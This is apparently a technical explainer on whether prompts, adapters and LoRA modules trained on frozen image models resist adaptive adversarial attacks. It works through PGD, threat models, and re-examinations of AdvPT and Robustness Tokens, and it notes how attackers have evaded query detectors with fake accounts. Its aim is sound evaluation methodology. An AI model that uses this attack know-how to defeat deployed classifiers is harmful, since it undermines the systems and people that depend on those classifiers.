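# Testing whether prompts and adapters on frozen models are robust to adaptive attacks

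## Frozen models, small added modules and the robustness claimed for them

Parameter-efficient adaptation fits a large pretrained model (the frozen backbone) to a new task by leaving its weights unchanged and training a small added module, which can be a prompt, an adapter or a low-rank update. The usual motive is to save storage. *Visual Prompt Tuning* (Jia, Tang and colleagues, 2022) adapted one image model to 24 tasks. Retraining the whole model for each task required storing about 24 times as many parameters as the original model has, while sharing one backbone and training a set of prompts for each task required 1.18 times as many.

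Some papers claim that these modules also make a classifier resist adversarial images, which are images altered slightly so that the classifier gets them wrong. Ordinary pretrained classifiers have almost no resistance to them. Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tested a standard ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and found 94.92% accuracy on the original test images and 0% on attacked ones. After they trained one pixel pattern per class and left the network unchanged, they reported 57.57% on the original images and about 34% on attacked ones. If the evaluators tried hard enough to break the defence for such figures to be reliable, the owner of a large model can protect it by training only a small added module.

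### Adversarial images, the budget ε and the attacker's access

Let x be an image with true label y. An image x′ is adversarial if it is close to x and the classifier gives it a label other than y. The most common measure of closeness is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε is the limit on that change. A typical budget is 8/255, or about 0.031, when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The attacker can then change every value in the image at once, each by up to eight steps up or down on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

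The budget is a conventional proxy for a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) did much to establish this convention in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, but they also called for fuller notions of visual similarity. A robustness claim therefore applies only to a stated ε and distance measure.

A robustness claim also applies to a stated level of attacker access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one where the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defence, but not the outcome of any random draws made at test time. In the black-box setting, the attacker doesn't have the weights and must work from the classifier's outputs on chosen images or from a substitute model. White-box access matters because it lets the attacker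 compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error.

### Where each module enters the computation

Write f for the frozen backbone. A pixel prompt is a learned pattern v that the user adds to the image before the backbone processes it:

f(x + v)

Bahng, Jahanian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models*, trained a single pattern v for a whole dataset and added it to every test image. Their preferred shape was a frame 30 pixels wide around the edge of a 224 × 224 image, with 69,840 trained values. The pattern v and an attacker's perturbation δ are both added to the image, giving f(x + δ + v), but ε limits only δ, and Bahng and colleagues set no limit on how visible v may be.

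Token prompts belong to vision transformers. Such a network cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector (a token), adds one extra token c that will carry the class decision, and passes the whole sequence through layers L₁ to L_N. A token prompt is a set P of learned vectors placed in that sequence. Jia and colleagues gave the two standard versions. With prompts at the input only, the first layer computes

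[c₁, Z₁, E₁] = L₁([c₀, P, E₀])

where E₀ holds the patch tokens and Z₁ is whatever the layer makes of the prompts, which then travels on through the network. With prompts in every layer, each layer discards the previous layer's output at the prompt positions and receives fresh learned vectors:

[cᵢ, –, Eᵢ] = Lᵢ([cᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ₋₁])

For a base-sized transformer with 86 million weights, adding 50 prompts increases the parameter count by 0.04% if they are only at the input and by 0.53% if they are in every layer. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) uses this division and also lists newer methods that generate different tokens for each image, which makes the module a function of x.

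Text prompts apply to CLIP and similar vision-language models, which have one encoder for images and another, g, for text. CLIP classifies by comparing the image's feature vector f(x) with the text features of each class description, such as "a photo of a dog". Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, replaced the words around the class name with learned vectors V₁ to V_M, 16 of them by default, and kept both encoders frozen:

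p(class i | x) ∝ exp( cos( g(V₁ … V_M, nameᵢ), f(x) ) / τ )

Here cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a fixed scaling constant. The learned vectors do not enter the image encoder, which stays unchanged. After training, the text features are constants, so a learned text prompt only replaces the class vectors that f(x) is compared with. An attacker's perturbation therefore changes f(x) exactly as it did before.

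An adapter sits inside the backbone. The design goes back to *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (2019), and Steitz and Roth (2024), in *Adapters Strike Back*, give its form for vision transformers. For a token's feature vector h,

h ↦ h + σ(h·W_down + b_down)·W_up + b_up

The first matrix reduces h from, say, 768 numbers to 8, σ is a non-linear function, and the second matrix expands the result back to 768. The adapter's position in the layer varies. Steitz and Roth compared four positions around the feed-forward block and got the best clean accuracy with the adapter after it, though the four averages were within one percentage point of each other. *AdaptFormer* (2022) places the adapter in parallel with that block. An attacker who rebuilds the model from a description has to get the adapter's position right.

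LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised for language models, changes a frozen weight matrix W₀ by adding the product of two thin trained matrices. For an input z to that matrix,

h = W₀z + (α/r)·BAz

where r is the small inner dimension and α a constant. There is no non-linearity between A and B, so the owner can add the scaled product to W₀ once and for all. After that merger the deployed network has the same architecture as the backbone and merely different weights. B starts at zero, which means that training begins from the backbone's exact behaviour, weaknesses to attack included.

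### Adversarial training when only the module learns

None of these modules resists attack merely by being there. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, a pixel prompt trained in the ordinary way left clean accuracy at 94.48% and accuracy under attack at 0%. The robustness claims nearly all rest on adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a min-max problem. Let F be the deployed classifier, backbone plus module, let φ be the module's parameters, and let L be a loss that grows as the classifier gives the true label less probability. Then the training problem is

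min over φ of 𝔼 [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( F(x + δ; φ), y ) ]

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed δ that maximizes the loss on this image. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses parameters that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. The original version trains all the network's weights, while this one trains only φ and keeps the backbone's weights fixed.

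That restriction is a reason to doubt the claimed robustness even before anyone runs an attack. Mądry and colleagues found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images, and an added module often holds less than one per cent of the model's parameters. Chen and colleagues adversarially trained a single pixel prompt, shared by all images, which reached 16.9% accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy to 27.75%. They attributed this to the limited capacity of one universal pattern and switched to one pattern per class. Modules that reach deeper into the network may do better. Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024), in *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, report about 40% accuracy under attack while tuning about 1% of the parameters. But a large gain from a very small module is surprising, so it needs correspondingly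 good evidence.

Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so trainers use an attack to approximate it. A model trained against an attack that misses adversarial images will not resist a stronger attack that finds them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that many defences their inventors had combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

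### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard attack, in training and in testing, is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It usually starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = clip( xₜ + α · sign( ∇L(F(xₜ), y) ) )

The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The attack uses only the sign of this rate, moves every pixel by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any pixel more than ε from its original value back to that limit. PGD-10 repeats this step ten times.

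Suppose an invented image has two pixels, x = (0.50, 0.20), and a classifier is right whenever the margin m = 4x₁ − 6x₂ − 0.55 is positive. At x the margin is 2.00 − 1.20 − 0.55 = 0.25, so the classifier is right. The attack starts from x, moves each pixel by α = 0.02 per step, and clips each pixel's total change to at most ε = 0.03. The loss rises as the margin falls, and the margin falls when x₁ decreases and x₂ increases, so the signs of the loss gradient are (−1, +1). The first step gives (0.48, 0.22), which needs no clipping. The margin there is 0.05, so the classifier is still right. The second step gives (0.46, 0.24), which is 0.04 away from the original in each pixel. Clipping returns it to (0.47, 0.23), where the margin is −0.05 and the classifier is wrong.

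In this case the attack provably did as well as any attack could. The margin is linear, so no change within the budget can lower it by more than 0.03 × (4 + 6) = 0.30, and PGD lowered it by exactly that amount. In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, so PGD can stop where the loss is high but not at its maximum.

### Why measured robust accuracy can only be too high

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after a given attack. If an attack succeeds on 600 of 1,000 images, robust accuracy is 40%. Those 600 count as failures whatever later attacks find, because each already has a version within the perturbation budget that the fixed classifier gets wrong. Some of the other 400 may have no such version, and others may have one that this attack failed to find. If a better attack breaks 150 more, robust accuracy falls to 25%. Robust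 accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on accuracy under the worst allowed perturbation, and stronger attacks give tighter bounds. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, applies this by counting an image as robust only if all four fail.

Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum. For five test images from each of two datasets, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss might exist. Results on their own CIFAR-10 model fit the conjecture fairly well. They reported 46% robust accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues later measured 47% with a new attack. But this evidence came from networks with usable gradients, trained either normally or adversarially,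 so it does not show that PGD comes close to the maximum against a defence that disturbs those gradients.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which means that adversarial images existed but the gradients did not lead to them. New attacks circumvented six of the seven completely and one partially. The six were left with between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without any adversarial training their inventors had combined them with. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues also noted that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas the defender must show that no attack can work.

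Defences continued to fail even after researchers began designing attacks for the particular defence they were testing. Two years later, nearly all new defences came with such adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen of these defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and circumvented every one using existing techniques, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended or baseline model. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues recommend attacking the whole defence, including pre-processing, for seven of the thirteen.

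### Two functions where there used to be one

An added module makes it easy to misidentify "the whole defence", because there are now two functions to attack. One is the frozen backbone f, which is often a public download with existing attack code. The other is the deployed classifier F, which is the backbone plus the module. An evaluator can make adversarial images on f and then test F on them. This transfer attack gives a valid upper bound on F's robust accuracy, but the bound may be very loose. Published descriptions do not always make clear which function the attacker targeted. Chen and colleagues define robust accuracy as accuracy on prompted adversarial examples "against the victim model θ", where θ is the pretrained model. Their training loss passes the perturbed image through the prompt, but the definition could describe a test on either function.

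The difference matters because, as Eskandar and colleagues point out for token prompts, the gradient of the bare model need not equal the gradient of the prompted one. The two-pixel image shows how much they can differ. The backbone's margin is still 4x₁ − 6x₂ − 0.55, and an added module contributes 4 − 8x₁. At the clean image, where x₁ = 0.50, the module contributes zero and the margin stays at 0.25. The image that broke the backbone, (0.47, 0.23), now has a margin of −0.05 + 0.24 = 0.19, so F classifies it correctly. But the combined margin is 3.45 − 4x₁ − 6x₂, which falls when both pixels increase. An end-to-end attack, which also takes its gradient through the module, therefore reaches (0.53, 0.23), where the margin is −0.05 and F is wrong. Both attacked images are within ε of the clean image. Someone who attacked only the backbone would count the clean image as robust and credit the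 module.

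## Deciding what the attacker knows about the module

An evaluator may attack only the frozen backbone by mistake, but some do so on purpose because they assume that the attacker doesn't know the added module. Their scores then support a narrower claim than robustness in general. How narrow depends on which of four kinds of attacker they assume.

| The attacker knows | How the attack works | What a high score can support |
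|---|---|---|
| The public backbone only | Makes adversarial images on the backbone f and sends them to the deployed classifier F | Images made for the public model do little harm to this deployment |
| CLIP's image encoder only | Pushes the image's features away from where they were, without using the class descriptions | The class descriptions tolerate the feature changes that this attack produces |
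| Everything except the module's trained values | Trains a substitute module by the published recipe, or queries F | The deployment resists an informed attacker while the module stays secret |
| Everything | Takes the gradient through F, module included | The classifier itself is robust, as far as the attacks are strong |

An attacker who knows the module can always ignore it and attack the backbone, so the best attack with full knowledge is at least as strong as the best attack without that knowledge. A high score under full knowledge is therefore also evidence of robustness to attackers who know less, but testing only against an uninformed attacker provides no evidence of robustness to an informed one.

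The usual requirement to test against an adaptive attack leaves open which attacker to assume. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is completely specified and restricted only by the threat model. A paper can meet this definition by assuming in its threat model that the attacker lacks knowledge of the module, so it has to justify that assumption as well as the attack.

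### The case for a secret module

*Adversarial robustness via stochastic regularization of neural activation sensitivity* (2020) uses "security by obscurity", a term from cryptanalysis, for any defence that fails adaptive attacks. Cryptographers also rely on secrets, but they publish the cipher and hide only the key, which the owner can easily change if someone steals it.

A small module seems easy to keep secret and replace, like a key. In *Robustness Tokens*, Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025) trained ten extra tokens for a large vision transformer in just under 200 steps of eight images each. Training this short would let an owner replace the tokens every week or give each customer a different set, which would be impractical with the backbone. Many attackers will also craft their images on the public backbone because it is the easiest model to attack, so a module that makes those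 images less effective has some practical value.

The analogy between a module and a key is weaker than it looks. A key is chosen at random from an enormous set, and a nearly correct guess at it is worthless. But a module is trained on an objective that the attacker can read in the paper, and a nearly correct guess may be good enough, since PGD needs only the sign of the gradient at each pixel and can succeed with many of those signs wrong. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might train their own tokens and use them to build a better attack. They reply that the defender can vary the number of tokens, their values and the layers that receive them, and they leave the question of how well an attacker could infer these choices to further research.

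To measure how well an attack works without access to the real module, an evaluator can train several substitutes by the published recipe, with different random starts and sizes, and make images that attack the average of their losses. The evaluator then tests the images on a module that played no part in the attack. If they work nearly as well as images made on the real module, replacing the module will achieve little. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) proposes a similar approach for text prompts. It points out that images made against one template for "dog" may not work against a description such as "a barking animal", and proposes attacking the average features of several descriptions instead.

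A module can also leak. It is a small file that must be present wherever the classifier runs, so an owner who ships the classifier to customers' devices ships the module too. Replacing a leaked module helps only after the owner notices the leak.

An attacker who never obtains the module can still query the deployed classifier, whose outputs already include the module's effect. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of query attack. Score-based attacks use the returned probabilities, for instance to estimate the gradient from small changes to the image, while decision-based attacks need only the predicted label. Both usually take many queries, each closely resembling the last, so the owner may be able to detect them. Wang and colleagues compare each incoming image with stored features of earlier queries, and report detecting seven query attacks more than 99% of the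 time within five queries. They also report that attackers evaded one earlier detector by spreading their queries over fake accounts, and others by making successive queries less alike. If a robustness claim depends on blocking queries, the defence that blocks them therefore needs its own adaptive evaluation.

### AdvPT before and after the attack used its prompt

*Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) trains a text prompt to help CLIP recognise attacked images. The method, AdvPT, keeps both encoders frozen. It first attacks each training image once, running PGD-10 on the image encoder with ε = 8/255. The attack ignores the classes and maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference, between the features of the clean and attacked images. AdvPT stores the attacked features and then, without running the image encoder again,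 trains 32 vectors in the text prompt so that the stored features match the description of the correct class.

In the AdvPT evaluation, the attacker had the weights of both encoders but no knowledge of the prompt tuning. The main test was PGD-40 with ε = 16/255 and the same feature objective as in training. On CLIP ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised accuracy under this attack from 6.6% to 19.9% on ImageNet and from 6.4% to 37.4% on Flowers, and it also raised accuracy on all six other datasets.

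This attack doesn't use the class descriptions, so apart from random starts, it produces the same features whichever text prompt CLIP uses. AdvPT had adjusted its class descriptions to features of this kind, so the defender in effect acted after seeing the attack. Suppose the budget lets an attacker move an image's features by 10 units in one direction or by 6 in another. An attack that maximizes the change moves them in the first direction and crosses a class boundary 8 units away. Training then shifts that boundary to 12 units away but leaves another boundary 5 units away in the second direction. The old attack now fails, but an attacker who knows where the boundaries are can move the features in the second direction and succeed.

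As a control, Zhang and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's frozen features, using clean images. With ViT-B/16, it kept between 4.1% and 13.8% accuracy under PGD-40 on seven datasets. AdvPT did far better on the same datasets, so its gains did not come from extra training data alone. Exposure to the attacked features is the more likely cause.

The undefended model's accuracy already suggested that the attack was weak. At 16/255, plain CLIP kept 24.4% accuracy on the Pets dataset, and the larger ViT-L/14 version kept 50.3%. AutoAttack reduced both to 0.0% on every dataset. AdvPT scored between about 3% and 30% under AutoAttack, depending on the dataset and the version of CLIP. But if AutoAttack followed the stated threat model, it used ordinary class descriptions, which match the ones plain CLIP uses but not the ones AdvPT uses.

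Several of the same researchers later gave the attacker access to the learned prompt. In *NAP-Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the earlier threat model "restricted" and say its attacker had access only to the image encoder, although the 2023 paper had also allowed access to the text encoder. Their new attack maximises the classification loss of the complete classifier. They used it mainly to present a successor for which they claim much higher robustness, but they included AdvPT among the baselines.

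| | 2023 evaluation | 2025 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attack uses the learned prompt | No | Yes |
| Quantity the attack maximises | Change in image features | Classification loss |
| PGD steps | 40 | 100 |
| ε | 16/255 | 1/255 |
| ImageNet, plain CLIP / AdvPT | 6.6% / 19.9% | 2.7% / 1.5% |
| Flowers, plain CLIP / AdvPT | 6.4% / 37.4% | 3.2% / 4.3% |

In the 2025 paper, AdvPT's accuracy under PGD-100 averages 5.2% over eleven datasets, compared with 6.7% for plain CLIP. Under AutoAttack, AdvPT averages 0.1% and plain CLIP 0.0%.

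The paper prints the same PGD averages for ViT-B/16 and the smaller ViT-B/32, 5.2% for AdvPT and 6.7% for plain CLIP, but the individual results don't match them. Those results average about 4.4% for AdvPT and 6.0% for CLIP on ViT-B/16, and about 6.3% and 4.9% on ViT-B/32, where AdvPT is slightly ahead. The data therefore support the claim that AdvPT makes hardly any difference once the attacker has the prompt, but not the claim that it makes CLIP worse.

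This conclusion holds despite the different budgets. Every image within 1/255 of the original is also within 16/255, so an attacker with the 2023 budget could reuse every successful image from 2025. The accuracy of the prompt tested in the 2025 paper therefore cannot exceed 1.5% at 16/255 on the same ImageNet sample. That prompt was probably retrained, since its clean accuracy differs slightly from the original's, but the method is the same.

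The comparison doesn't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from knowing the prompt, because the loss and the number of steps also changed. Plain CLIP has no secret prompt, yet its ImageNet accuracy also fell, from 6.6% to 2.7%, with a sixteenth of the budget. A better attack would have exposed part of AdvPT's weakness even without access to the learned vectors.

The remaining claim, about attackers who don't know the prompt, is also modest. In the 2023 paper, plain CLIP had 60.7% accuracy on adversarial Flowers images made using a separate ResNet-50 model, while AdvPT had 79.0%, a gain of 18.3 points. AdvPT also raised accuracy on clean Flowers images by 16.2 points, so most of this gain could come from classifying flowers better in general. On ImageNet, AdvPT gained 1.6 points under the same attack, less than the 3.0 points it gained on clean images.

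### Robustness Tokens and an attack that leaves them out

Pulfer and colleagues make secrecy part of the design. They append a set r of learned tokens to the input of DINOv2, a public vision transformer, and train only r, to maximise

cos( f([r, x]), f(x) ) + cos( f([r, x_adv]), f(x) )

The first term keeps the features of a clean image close to what they were without the tokens. The second pulls the features of an attacked image back to those of the clean one. The attacked image x_adv comes from PGD on f alone, so the tokens are never attacked, even during training. The procedure therefore omits the inner maximisation over the deployed classifier that defines adversarial training.

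Pulfer and colleagues report that adding the tokens to the base-sized model raised its ImageNet accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 50.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.4% to 83.1%. For the large model, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.3% to 62.9%. Under AutoAttack, accuracy with the tokens was 46.4% for the base model and 60.1% for the large one.

But they made all these adversarial images, including AutoAttack's, on the original DINOv2. None of the reported tests gives the attacker the tokens or uses substitute ones. The paper still calls the attacks white-box because the attacker knows the original model and its training data. Under the definition of Athalye and colleagues, a white-box attacker also knows the defence, so these are transfer attacks. Running AutoAttack on the original model usefully shows that the tokens handle several kinds of image made for plain DINOv2, but it doesn't test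 attacks made for DINOv2 with tokens.

The attacks also changed images less than their stated budget of 8/255 suggests. Pulfer and colleagues required a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of how closely two images match, of at least 40 decibels. That limits the root-mean-square change to 0.01, or about 2.6/255. Changing every pixel by the full 8/255 would give a ratio of about 30 decibels, below the minimum.

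It is unclear how well the tokens would protect against an attacker who anticipates them. Every set of tokens is trained towards the same target, the original features f(x), and Pulfer and colleagues found that one token corrects much of the damage and that more than ten add little. Both facts suggest that an attacker's substitute tokens might work much like the secret ones, but only an attack using substitutes could show this. For now, the results support the claim that the tokens protect DINOv2 from adversarial images made using DINOv2 without them.

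### What knowing the text prompt is worth to an attacker

Neither case shows how much keeping the module secret helps by itself, because the AdvPT evaluations changed several things at once and the tokens were never tested against an informed attack. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, changed only the text prompt. They wrote six prompts for CLIP, including the bare class name, "a photo of a" followed by the class name, and two strings of meaningless characters. They used each prompt to make a set of adversarial images with PGD-100, then tested each set on CLIP with all six prompts in turn, averaging the results over eleven datasets.

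In five of six cases, the attack was strongest when its prompt matched the classifier's. In the sixth, another prompt did better by 0.06 percentage points. But no mismatch raised the classifier's accuracy under attack by more than 3.3 points, so hiding a hand-written prompt gives almost no protection. For example, when CLIP used "a photo of a", its accuracy was 10.40% against the matching attack, 10.59% against an attack made with "an image of a", and 13.61% against one made with random letters.

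Learned prompts gave a different result. Li and colleagues learned prompts by adversarial training, a method they call APT, and attacked the finished classifier with ε = 4/255. Accuracy was 24.76% when the attack used the learned prompt and 35.26% to 37.92% when it used one of the six written prompts. For a variant with separate learned vectors for each class, attacks using the learned prompt reduced accuracy to 27.05%, while attacks using a written prompt reduced it to between 42.04% and 44.17%. An evaluator who attacked with an ordinary template would therefore have overstated robust accuracy by 10 to 17 points, even with the same network, ε and kind of attack.

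Li and colleagues took the lower figures as their main results, so their evaluation already assumed an attacker who knows the prompt. Against that attacker, APT still improved on hand-written prompts, which scored 10.34% in the same test. The improvement depends on the image encoder, though. Theirs had already been adversarially fine-tuned, and they report that APT cannot effectively protect an encoder with only standard training. AdvPT's collapse on standard CLIP is consistent with this. *MoAPT* (2025) re-ran AdvPT in Li and colleagues' setting and reports an average of 13.13% under PGD-100. If that setting included the fine-tuned encoder, that may explain why this figure is higher than the one in the 2025 re-evaluation.

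Another experiment by Li and colleagues is relevant to how AdvPT and Robustness Tokens are trained. They trained some prompts on images from a fixed attack, which always used "a photo of a", and others on images that PGD made afresh against the current prompt. With 16 training images per class, robust accuracy was 12.30% after training against the fixed attack and 20.19% after training against the updated one. Hand-written prompts had 10.3%, so training against an attack that ignored the module added only about two percentage points. Text prompts and input tokens work differently, so the result may not carry over to Robustness Tokens, but it is a reason to expect them to be much less robust under an informed attack.

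### Wording the threat model

Even careful papers can leave the attacker's position unclear. Li and colleagues write that attackers "can only manipulate images and have no access to the inference prompt", yet their own attack computes its loss with that prompt. They presumably mean that the attacker can read the prompt but cannot alter it. A threat model should therefore state separately what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change. For a claim of general robustness, a paper could write:

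> The attacker knows the architecture and weights of the backbone; the type, position and trained values of the module; all text prompts; and all preprocessing. The attacker does not know the outcome of random draws at test time. The attacker can change only the pixels of a test image, each by at most ε = 4/255. Every gradient attack computes gradients through the complete deployed classifier, and the attacker can query it without limit.

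A paper that relies on a secret module needs more words, because it has to say how long the secret must last and what the attacker can do in the meantime. Its authors always have the module themselves, so they can also measure what happens if it leaks:

> The attacker knows everything listed above except the module's trained values. They have the training code and data from the same distribution, and can train substitute modules. The owner replaces the module every [period], and the attacker can make at most [number] queries in that time. Robust accuracy is [a] for images made by attacking the bare backbone, [b] for images made by attacking [number] substitutes with different random starts, [c] under query attacks within this limit, and [d] when the attacker has the module.

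If only [a] is available, the claim should be no broader than "The classifier resists adversarial images that an attacker makes on the public backbone without taking the module into account."

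## Taking the gradient through the added module

An attack with full knowledge needs the gradient of the classifier that makes the deployed decisions. The simplest way to get it is to write that classifier as one function of the raw image and give the attack code nothing else:

F(x) = head( backbone with module( normalise( resize(x) ) ) )

Here x is the image as an attacker would submit it, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The output is a list of logits, the class scores before they become probabilities. A pixel prompt goes wherever the deployed system adds it, either before or after resizing. Token prompts, adapters and LoRA matrices go inside the backbone. For CLIP, the head must use the learned text prompt.

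The evaluation then has five steps:

1. Load every trained part, including the head, and switch the network to evaluation mode. In training mode, dropout disables random units, and batch normalisation makes the result for one image depend on the others in its batch.
2. Run the same clean images through F and through the deployed system, and confirm that the logits agree up to rounding error. Equal accuracy isn't enough, because two different functions can have the same accuracy.
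3. Check the gradient on a few images. For a random direction u and a small number h, the slope [L(F(x + hu), y) − L(F(x − hu), y)] / 2h should be close to the product of u and the gradient that the code computes.
4. Maximise L(F(x + δ), y) over all δ that change no pixel by more than ε and keep every pixel between 0 and 1.
5. Pass the finished images through the deployed system and count its correct answers.

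Steps 2 and 3 take minutes and catch most of the common slips.

| Slip | Effect | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack's forward pass leaves out the prompt, or uses the original head | The attack becomes a transfer attack, and robust accuracy looks too high | The logits differ from the deployed ones |
| The code detaches the output of an adapter, so no gradient flows back through it | The logits are right, but the gradient lacks the adapter's contribution | The measured slope differs from the computed one |
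| The code applies ε after normalisation | The real budget is smaller than the stated one | The largest pixel change in the finished images is below ε |
| The attack changes the enlarged image instead of the original | The attacker gets changes that no image of the original size could produce | The finished images have the wrong size |
| The network is in training mode during the attack | The attack optimises a randomly altered network | Two runs on one image give different logits |

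Detaching matters only for tensors that depend on the image. A learned token prompt is the same for every image, so detaching the prompt itself doesn't change the gradient with respect to the image. An adapter's output does depend on the image, and so does a prompt that a small network generates from the image.

Mistakenly applying the perturbation limit to the normalised image instead of the original can make the allowed change much smaller. The usual ImageNet preprocessing divides each colour channel by about 0.225, which makes every pixel change about 4.4 times bigger. A limit of 8/255 on the normalised image therefore allows a change of only about 1.8/255 in the original.

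### A linear example

Suppose an image has four pixels and the frozen backbone classifies it correctly when the margin x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + x₄ exceeds some threshold. The module adds −2x₂ − 2x₄ to this margin, so the deployed classifier's margin is x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄. The module therefore changes the weights from (1, 1, −1, 1) to (1, −1, −1, −1).

An attack on the backbone moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, so it adds (−ε, −ε, +ε, −ε) to the image. This lowers the backbone's margin by 4ε. The deployed margin changes by −ε + ε − ε + ε, which is zero. An end-to-end attack adds (−ε, +ε, +ε, +ε) instead and lowers the deployed margin by 4ε, the most any attack can achieve. If the clean image is 0.10 above the threshold and ε is 8/255, the end-to-end attack moves it to about 0.025 below the threshold, while the attack on the backbone leaves it 0.10 above.

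The deployed classifier's gradient is the same at every point, and following it for one step finds the worst allowed image, so this example involves no gradient masking. The attack on the backbone failed because it used the backbone's gradient instead of the deployed classifier's. Extra steps and random restarts would not help, since that attack has already reached the worst image for the backbone. A score that stays level as the number of steps grows is therefore not evidence that the attack targeted the right function.

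The example also shows why the logit check can't replace the gradient check. If the code includes the module but detaches its output, it computes the correct margin, x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄, but the wrong gradient, (1, 1, −1, 1), so the attack again achieves nothing.

In real networks, the signs of the two gradients usually agree on more than half of the pixels. If n weights all have the same size and a fraction a of the signs agree, the attack on the backbone lowers the deployed margin by (2a − 1)nε, compared with nε for the end-to-end attack. If 60% of the signs agree, the backbone attack has a fifth of the full effect. An evaluator can measure the agreement on a few images to estimate how far a transfer attack will fall short.

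A pixel prompt adds a fixed pattern v to the input image x. In a linear model, this leaves the weights unchanged, so attacks with and without v would be identical. In a deep network, the gradient at x + v differs from the gradient at x, so an attack that leaves out v uses the wrong gradient.

### Prompt-tuned transformers under both attacks

Eskandar and colleagues measured the difference on ViT-B, the base-sized vision transformer. They trained token prompts for CIFAR-10 with two established defences, ordinary adversarial training and TRADES. TRADES trains on clean images while penalising any difference between the predictions for clean and attacked versions. They tested some prompts only at the input and others in every layer. When prompts were in every layer, they also trained the patch embedding, which turns image patches into tokens.

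They then attacked the finished classifiers with PGD-10, once without the prompt in the attack's forward pass and once with it. They also ran the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) without the prompt. FGSM moves every pixel by the full ε in a single step.

| Trained parts | Defence | Clean | PGD-10 without prompt | FGSM without prompt | PGD-10 through prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input prompts | Adversarial training | 93.21% | 87.62% | 78.92% | 1.15% |
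| Input prompts | TRADES | 89.79% | 84.87% | 79.65% | 1.01% |
| Prompts in every layer, patch embedding | Adversarial training | 94.84% | 90.30% | 82.49% | 3.04% |
| Prompts in every layer, patch embedding | TRADES | 92.64% | 89.65% | 85.93% | 3.17% |

An evaluator who left out the prompt would have reported 87.62% robust accuracy for a classifier that has at most 1.15%. When Li and colleagues attacked CLIP with the wrong text prompt, the overstatement was only 10 to 17 points. One likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues used the current prompt in their training attacks, while the transformer baselines' training attacks left it out. Evaluating those baselines without the prompt therefore repeated the attack they had been trained against.

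Eskandar and colleagues also ran two black-box attacks on the classifiers with prompts in every layer. RayS queries the deployed classifier and uses only the labels it returns. AdaEA makes adversarial images using a group of other models, then transfers them to the classifier. The classifiers trained with ordinary adversarial training kept 5.06% accuracy under RayS and 66.55% under AdaEA, and those trained with TRADES kept 11.71% and 66.27%. A transformer with all its weights trained by TRADES kept 56.78% and 61.73%. The prompt-tuned baselines resisted images from other models slightly better than the fully fine-tuned transformer did, but had little defence against direct attacks.

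### Obfuscated gradients or the wrong function

Eskandar and colleagues conclude that existing defences suffer from gradient obfuscation when combined with prompt tuning. They specifically diagnose "shattered gradients", where the model's gradient is incorrect and following it doesn't properly maximise the loss. Their main evidence is that FGSM, a single-step attack, did more damage than PGD-10 in all four rows. Multi-step attacks normally do better on the model that supplies the gradient, so the reverse is a recognised sign of gradient masking.

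The sign is informative only if the attack uses the gradient of the classifier under test. Here both attacks used the gradient of the transformer without its prompt, which makes them transfer attacks. One-step attacks often transfer better than multi-step ones. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) found multi-step attacks "somewhat less transferable" on ImageNet. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) likewise says that iterative attacks cause more errors on the model they target but transfer at lower rates. *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020) says only that single-step attacks are "sometimes more transferable".

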